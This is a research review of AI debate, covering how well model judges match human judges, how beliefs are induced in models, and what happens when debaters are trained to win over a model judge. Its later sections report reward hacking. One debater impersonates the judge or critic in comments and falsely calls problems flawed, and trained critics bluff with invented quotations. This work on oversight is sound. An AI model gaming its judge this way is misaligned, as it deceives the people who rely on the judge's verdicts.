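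Model judges can share errors, so agreement between them is a weak substitute for checking them against people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human ratings of chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective scales, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their correlation with human ratings was only 58% and 66% as high as the correlation among people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), on a competition for debating systems, also found strong agreement among leading model judges and attributed part of it to model family.

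In Han and Kim's results, three models from different companies all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Han and Kim caution that one human verdict per case isn't enough to tell whether the models share a bias or the voter made an odd choice that any competent judge would reject.

### How closely people agree with one another

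Disagreement among people limits how well any model can match a particular person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people gave the same answer only 56% of the time. A model matched the majority view 72% of the time, but these figures aren't directly comparable because a majority view varies less than one person's answer. For a fairer comparison, the paper left out one person at a time and compared both that person's answers and the model's with those of the rest. The model matched the rest at least as well as the person did in 84% of these comparisons.

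Yang and colleagues made similar comparisons on two sets of judgements. On the first, people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.92 and the best model reached 0.75, so the model was missing something people largely agreed on. On the second, people reached only 0.56 and the best model 0.62. Without the human figures, the two models would look like similar, moderately good judges. Researchers therefore need several people's verdicts on each debate to validate a model judge.

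Agreement between models and people also depends on the type of question. When Mukherjee and colleagues' raters checked whether an answer met specific, verifiable requirements, the models' agreement with people rose to 88% of the human level. Most debate experiments use questions with a known correct answer, so they may be testing model judges on the kind of question where models judge most like people.

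## Do model judges hold and revise beliefs as people do?

Khan and colleagues' debates were about science-fiction stories, on which the judges had no prior opinion to defend. On many other questions, people have already made up their minds, so the debate has to change beliefs as well as supply facts. A researcher who replaces these people with a model assumes that the model will keep or give up a belief roughly as they would. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and Carro and colleagues both tested this by showing similar debates to people and to models, and reached different conclusions about the models.

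### Belief bias

Psychologists usually study belief bias with syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two with the same structure. In the first, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the second, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Neither argument is valid. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises of the first could still be true, but its conclusion would be false. People often accept the first argument anyway because its conclusion is true, and they usually reject the second.

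*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid syllogisms 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but less often.

Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reviews several accounts. In one, people accept a conclusion they already believe without checking it, and reason carefully only about one they don't believe. In another, belief matters only when the premises are consistent with the conclusion but don't prove it. If the first account is right, an opposing debater could help a great deal by giving the judge a reason to check a claim the judge already believes.

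People also rate everyday arguments more highly when they agree with the claim, according to research reviewed in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*. This isn't always a mistake. Someone whose belief rests on many reliable sources has good reason to keep it after reading one new text, as *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out. A judge who keeps a belief after a debate may therefore be biased or simply well informed, and an experiment has to count changes of mind in both directions to tell which.

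Some models show the same bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models' accuracy on syllogisms where logic agreed with common sense and on others where the two conflicted. Twelve models did better when logic and common sense agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, dropped from 82.0% to 35.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 100% to 98.6%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had a gap of 28 points. On this evidence, a small model judge might share people's belief bias and a leading one might have almost none, though the arguments tested were only three lines long.

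### How to give a model a belief

Researchers can recruit people who already hold a mistaken belief, but they generally have to induce one in a model judge, because language models usually give the accepted answer.

The simplest way to give a model judge a belief is to state it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A second way is to add a persona. Carro and colleagues drew one attribute at random from each of five categories, such as religion and political affiliation. The personas in the Covid-19 study were much more detailed. Each was based on a real participant's age, education, income, politics, religion, and yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about the virus.

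The third way is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Carro and colleagues had small open models answer 50 science questions in character, for example as someone with little scientific training and a lifelong fear of flying. They subtracted the average activations for the model's ordinary answers from the average for the in-character answers, which gave a direction v associated with the character. While the model judged, they adjusted its activations h at eight successive layers:

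h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations already point in the character's direction, and τ is a minimum level. If the minimum is 5 and the measure is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v, and if the measure is above 5, it adds nothing.

This third method worked worst on its own. The models' answers before the debate matched the intended belief 58.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a system prompt and 79.0% for all three methods together. It also damaged knowledge it should have preserved. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was right 72.3% of the time with no induced belief but 61.5% when the altered activations were supposed to make it well informed.

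All three methods make a model answer as if it held a belief. It is an open question whether the model then holds one in anything like the human sense, and Carro and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on what would count as doing so.

### Covid-19 claims

For the human half of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Of these, 34 had mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, and called it true or false. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as a single consultant, and cited both reliable and unreliable websites. The judge could ask questions between rounds, and judged the claim again at the end.

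| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but consultancy hurt the mainstream judges. When they started with the right answer and a dishonest consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. A general habit of distrust may have protected the sceptics.

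Debate also made the judges' stated probabilities more accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

The study is a weaker test of belief revision than it looks, because sceptics and mainstream judges began almost equally accurate. Their general views on the pandemic barely predicted whether they would get a specific claim right, so debate had little mistaken belief to correct. The comparison between the two formats is also flawed, because the consultancies came first and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Some of debate's advantage may come from having better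 and more practised judges, although judges started with similar accuracy in both formats.

Models then judged debates on the same subject. With no persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time, almost the same as people (70.1%). GPT-4o with the participants' personas was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also had the persona. The paper concludes that persona judges have potential for supervising advanced AI systems.

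This gain is hard to attribute to the personas because the persona judges were also given rules about evidence that the plain judges weren't. They were told, for instance, to treat a piece of evidence as verified only if it came with a web address, and to challenge claims that lacked a proper citation. Rules like these could improve any judge, and the study didn't test them without the personas. The judge also wasn't weaker than the debaters, since all of them were GPT-4o.

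The researchers repeated the study with climate claims, using only model judges. The judges' accuracy was again steadier with debate than with consultancy, where a dishonest consultant sharply lowered it. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored well.

### Scientific discoveries, with people as judges

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people's beliefs would be weaker but would matter more to the answer. Their participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Anyone who believes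 the false general statement is likely to choose the false specific one.

The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had to stay consistent with the matching general statement. The one defending the false account of American policy therefore had to deny that supersonic airliners had ever worked properly. It argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and its opponent cited Concorde as a counterexample.

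Of the 92 people who judged such a debate alone, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a statistically significant difference. Consultancy had no such effect. Of the 80 people who judged a consultancy, 41 were right before and 39 after, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than in debate.

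The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because this group started unusually low. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither gain was significant by itself. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. A split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance. Debate therefore seems to have improved people's accuracy, by about 10 points.

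They were still poor judges. If all 92 people in the first group had decided by tossing a coin, there would have been about a one in eleven chance of 53 or more being right. Those who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, a large gain, but they were still wrong more often than right.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the margin of error on the comparison runs from 13 points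 worse to 15 points better, so the study could have missed a substantial loss.

### Models left with their own knowledge

Without an induced belief, the leading models answered most of the questions correctly before the debate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, a drop that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). It fell by 7.8 points after consultancy, which was significant. The other three leading models' scores barely changed.

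Changes in accuracy are a poor way to compare these judges with people, since a judge that starts at 93% can't gain 16 points. It is fairer to compare the share of mistakes each judge corrected and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones. Both can be calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy, before → after | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost |
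|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups) | 48.5% → 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

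Seen this way, the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, doesn't fit these models well. Three of the five corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and all five lost a smaller share of their right answers. Only Claude Sonnet 4 corrected a clearly smaller share of its mistakes than people did. The counts are small, and they include repeat judgments, because each model judged every debate twice with the arguments in a different order. GPT-5.2's 30 mistakes may come from only 15 or so questions. Some of the mistakes could be errors in the answer key, since no domain expert checked the statements.

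The small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also declined, though not significantly. These models strongly favoured whichever argument came first, so most of the decline had little to do with belief. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the correct side went first and 27.3% when it went second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

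Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the open models may be too weak to follow it. People don't fit this pattern easily, because they presumably had the widest gap and still benefited. GPT-5.2 also benefited, even though it had one of the narrowest gaps. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they never varied the gap while keeping everything else the same.

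### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues wanted model judges to start out wrong as often as people do, so they put a true general belief in half of the system prompts and a false one in the other half. The last column shows how many of the mistakes made under a false belief were corrected by the debate.

| Judge | True belief, before → after | False belief, before → after | Mistakes corrected under a false belief |
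|---|---|---|---|
| People (their own beliefs) | 64.6% → 70.2% | 28.0% → 44.1% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 4% |

In this half of the experiment, people did correct more of their mistakes than any of the models, but the models varied a great deal. Averaged over true and false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 9.8 points (p < 0.001), about as much as the 324 people did, and GPT-4o improved by 7.1 points (p = 0.022), so the claim that "Weaker AI models do not" is too strong even here. Claude Sonnet 4's drop under a false belief, from 13.1% to 8.1%, wasn't statistically significant.

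The most puzzling results came from GPT-5.2, which made good use of the debates when it had no assigned belief but abandoned most of its initially correct answers when its prompt included a false one. It was probably following instructions. The system prompt included instructions to respond authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that gives more weight to the first instruction will use the debate to find better arguments for its assigned view, while one that gives more weight to the second will look open-minded. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict may explain some of their mixed results. The human judges did not face it because nobody had assigned them a point of view.

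The results for Claude Sonnet 4 after consultancy, where the judge hears a single advocate, fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned a true one, so it moved somewhat away from the assigned belief in both cases. A debate always contains a case for the assigned belief, which a model trying to stay in character can accept.

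So the contrast between people and models is clearest where the models' beliefs are least like people's. Even there, the task limits how far the contrast generalizes. Each question depended on a single fact, with no long chain of reasoning to check, and the debaters had about 300 words each. A person who remembers Concorde can answer the supersonic question immediately. The human sample was also modest. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. No gain within the true-belief or false-belief groups was significant on its own.

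### Why the two studies disagree about models

Persona judges beat people on Covid-19 claims, while judges with induced beliefs finished close to people on scientific discoveries. Carro and colleagues suspect that the two studies' induced beliefs overrode the models' own knowledge to different degrees, and the materials support this. A Covid-19 persona might include the belief that masks don't work, but most claims were about other things, such as whether talking releases droplets that hang in the air for minutes, so the model could stay in character and still draw on its own knowledge. The false beliefs about discoveries nearly determined the answer, since a judge who has been told that supersonic aircraft don't exist can hardly agree that the United States banned them.

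The debates also differed in how much new information they could give the judge. The Covid-19 debaters cited sources and answered the judge's questions, whereas the relevant facts in the discovery debates were probably already in the models' training data. Carro and colleagues argue that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would also explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, which had no access to the story, gained so much from debate.

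### Juries

Carro and colleagues then asked whether several judges would resist a shared prejudice better than one. They sorted human participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

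These are the largest gains in the human experiments, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore added around four points to one person's accuracy. The groups also reused people from the earlier experiments, so their results don't independently confirm that debate works.

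People became more confident but not more accurate after discussing the debate in small online groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another experiment, each person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

Panels of models gained little from voting. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, and panels of seven went from 52.5% to 56.3%. Neither change was significant, nor was the difference between the panel sizes. The design made this outcome likely, because the researchers gave most members a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half. Three-member panels with a false majority were right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. The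 larger panels only had more members with the same planted false belief.

Deliberation between copies of one model lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022) when the copies had to agree, mostly because panels with a well-informed majority gave in to a misinformed member. When they didn't have to agree, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Carro and colleagues report that lone judges with the true belief gave in more often than lone judges with the false one, and suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive in such panels. In three-judge panels, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

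Mixed panels did better. Seven judges drawn from five models, each with its own demographic persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through deliberation (p = 0.006). Because the models and personas varied together, it's unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

### How closely a prompted judge resembles a person

A researcher might instead use a persona judge to predict how a certain kind of person would vote. The judge then needs to make the same mistakes as the real people and vary as much as they do, so high accuracy is not a merit if those people are often wrong.

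The model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments were too uniform compared with people. People's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time before the debate, whereas the models' induced beliefs matched their answers 87% of the time. Many people who doubted that a technology existed still answered a question about it correctly. A model with the same doubt in its prompt applied it in almost all its answers, so the variance of those answers was only about half that of people who shared the belief.

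The same treatment exaggerated the difference between groups. In the experiment that mixed one person with two models, the models with true beliefs were 62 to 66 points more accurate than those with false beliefs at every stage. For people, the difference was 27 to 32 points. Real sceptics and believers overlap much more than prompted ones do, and debate changed the sceptics' minds more easily.

People and models also differed in how their confidence related to accuracy. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample, so a developer could reasonably give confident human verdicts more weight. Models' confidence followed the belief they were assigned, and those assigned a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

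A detailed persona doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Covid-19 study compared the verdicts of people and models on the same claims. After consultancy, adding personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debate it made no real difference, with 67.9% agreement for plain models and 66.1% for persona models, even though the persona models were more accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, people and persona models with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time, and people and plain models about 58%. Actual agreement after debate was about 5 points above that level with personas and 10 points above it without them. By this measure, personas made GPT-4o's verdicts on Covid-19 claims slightly less like people's, although they improved its accuracy.

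## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a model judge?

Studies of how often a model judge agrees with people mostly use debaters that never trained against that judge, so the agreement figure is an average over the arguments those debaters happen to write. Training debaters to win over the judge shifts them toward arguments it scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake. A mistake too rare to affect the agreement figure can therefore become common.

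### How selection finds a rare flaw

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled arguments, is the simplest example of how optimizing against a model judge can reduce its agreement with people. Suppose the model has a flaw that people lack, 5% of a dishonest debater's sampled arguments exploit it, and the model and people agree on every other debate. If the debater samples one argument per debate, they agree 95% of the time. If it samples 16, the chance that at least one exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If the model always scores such an argument highest, agreement drops to 44%, even though the judge and the pool of possible arguments haven't changed. An honest opponent might prevent some of this by pointing out the trick.

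A much rarer flaw takes more samples to find. If one argument in 1,000 exploits it, best-of-16 sampling turns up such an argument in only 1.6% of debates, but best-of-1,000 does so in 63% of them. A researcher who compared the model judge with people on 500 ordinary debates would have a 61% chance of never seeing an example.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a score that looks sound until someone optimises against it. A system gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the score rewards. The three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the score ranks the common answers correctly and the rare one too high. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the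 following averages:

| Samples (n) | Chance of choosing the rare answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The score rises throughout the table. True quality rises at first, because the system is choosing the better of the two common answers, and then falls as the system increasingly chooses the rare one. Someone who could see only the score would continue optimizing after true quality had started to fall.

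### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring such a curve with people is expensive because each point needs many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers as people would. This "gold" model had six billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and had the gold model score the results.

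For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the average gold score, set to zero for the original language model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. The constant α is the rate at which the gold score first improves, and β determines how quickly the improvement gives way to exploitation of the proxy. Both depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

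The distance d grows slowly with n, from about 1.35 for best-of-16 to 2.43 for best-of-1,000 and 3.16 for best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which the model's weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores.

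Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall. With such noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for luck, but true quality would still rise with the score. If noise and quality had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall had another cause, such as a different kind of noise or answers outside the range where the proxy was reliable.

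The gold model was also a stand-in for people, trained on human preferences and with flaws of its own. The experiment therefore measured how far optimisation departed from the gold model's preferences, not people's. If a proxy had learned one of the gold model's mistakes, the experiment would have counted that mistake as correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, but it needn't rise and then fall. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same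 amount still ranks them perfectly, so selection does no harm. The harm depends on whether the behaviour that optimisation favours is also the behaviour the proxy gets wrong.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The largest useful K therefore grows only with log M, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles it.

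In all of this work, a single system produces an answer and a model scores it. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose a bad answer, so the curve might look different.

### Self-play with a judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the hidden science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues had used. Radhakrishnan had already tried this at Anthropic but had not found clear evidence that more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate.

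Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first trained on human verdicts from Michael et al. and Khan et al. Without this training, it gave overconfident probabilities and sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Using the untrained model would have made consultancy look worse than it would with a less gullible judge.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. After learning from existing debate transcripts, the model practised against itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one. The average confidence that the judge ended up with became the speech's reward, r. Training then pushed the model towards preferring speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

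σ(γr₀ − γr₁),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is a constant set to 7 for debate. If the judge ended at 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target was about 80%. The judge never saw an answer key during this process, and the debaters earned nothing for making it accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues tested the results on 433 questions. During training, the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). After consultants were trained in the same way, the judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve.

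Training also changed how the models argued. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge, but the consultants' correlated at only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultants learned what worked on one particular judge, while the debaters learned to argue better in general.

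The opponent's rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues also gave the judge two consultants' speeches for opposite answers, each written without seeing the other. The judge's accuracy with these paired speeches was 75% across all stages of training, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Debates with only one turn, where neither debater could reply, did as well as debates with two. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from the judge seeing arguments for both answers.

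These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and two rounds of training, which may not have been enough optimisation to reach the point where accuracy starts to fall. The second judge was another OpenAI model, so its agreement with the first is weak evidence about human judges.

### Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Google DeepMind like the 2024 comparison of nine tasks, applied much heavier training pressure. A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

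Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- In the single-player baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. Unlike a consultant, she chose which answer to defend.
- In debate, Bob read Alice's solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.
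- In training on verifiable answers, an answer key replaced the judge. This served as an approximate upper limit.

Outside this third condition, they used the answer key only to measure what was happening. Their measure of the judge was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN count the right and wrong answers that the judge classified correctly. FP counts the wrong answers it approved, and FN counts the right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gets 70 out of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 65 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Suppose Alice then learns to be more convincing without solving any more problems, and the judge now approves 68 right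 answers and 25 wrong ones. Her reward rises from 75% to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.25.

Much the same happened in the baseline. Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and Alice's own accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

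Under debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, which the paper reports as 45% of the performance gap.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from a difference of about two points, with three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think it matters less than the fact that accuracy didn't fall after its peak, and they are probably right. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so the baseline's peak would be of little use. But some of the stability may come from slower learning. They trained debate at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about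 half of each batch of examples taught Alice to solve problems.

The exploits also carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, performance with the answer key fell sharply on new problems, but rewards from the judge held up better. A trick that fools the judge tends to work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. In best-of-n, though, a debater has to find the trick again in every debate.

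Two other ways of protecting the judge failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than in the baseline, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she has nothing to learn from.

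Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

Even with the limits, Bob was a flawed critic. His original instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He usefully pointed out steps that she had skipped, but also quibbled about matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behavior in principle. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, and compare Bob to a lawyer whose job is to argue one side as hard as possible. But they didn't like how Bob used bold type and capital letters in the transcripts to insist that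 a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

The problem was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Flash Lite, by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped a good deal, raising her accuracy nearly to what it had been in the shorter debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal made no difference when the judge was stronger. Experiments that only prompt the debaters have mostly found little benefit from extra rounds, but they can't detect a benefit that appears only after critics have learned to bluff.

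Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the main judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy on mathematics problems rose throughout training. With the weaker judge, it rose more under debate than with a proposer alone, but less than with an answer key. Yet in debates with four turns, the judge became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mainly because it rejected more and more of the right ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and reversed itself in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

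The proposer could still improve because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a critic's attacks cut the judge's approval of right solutions from 90% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still gets eight times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The critic's hacking stops the proposer from improving only when it removes that difference, as Bob's did when he could write without limit. The two kinds of failure should therefore be measured separately, because the proposer's progress would not show up in a count of the judge's correct verdicts.

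Wells and colleagues' result comes from a single random seed, and their debaters had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and suggest that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words, for this reason. Differences in the judges, length limits or number of turns could also explain the difference in hacking between the two studies.

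### Whether the critic needs training

It isn't clear how much the results of debate training depend on the critic improving along with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and concluded that training the two together is essential.

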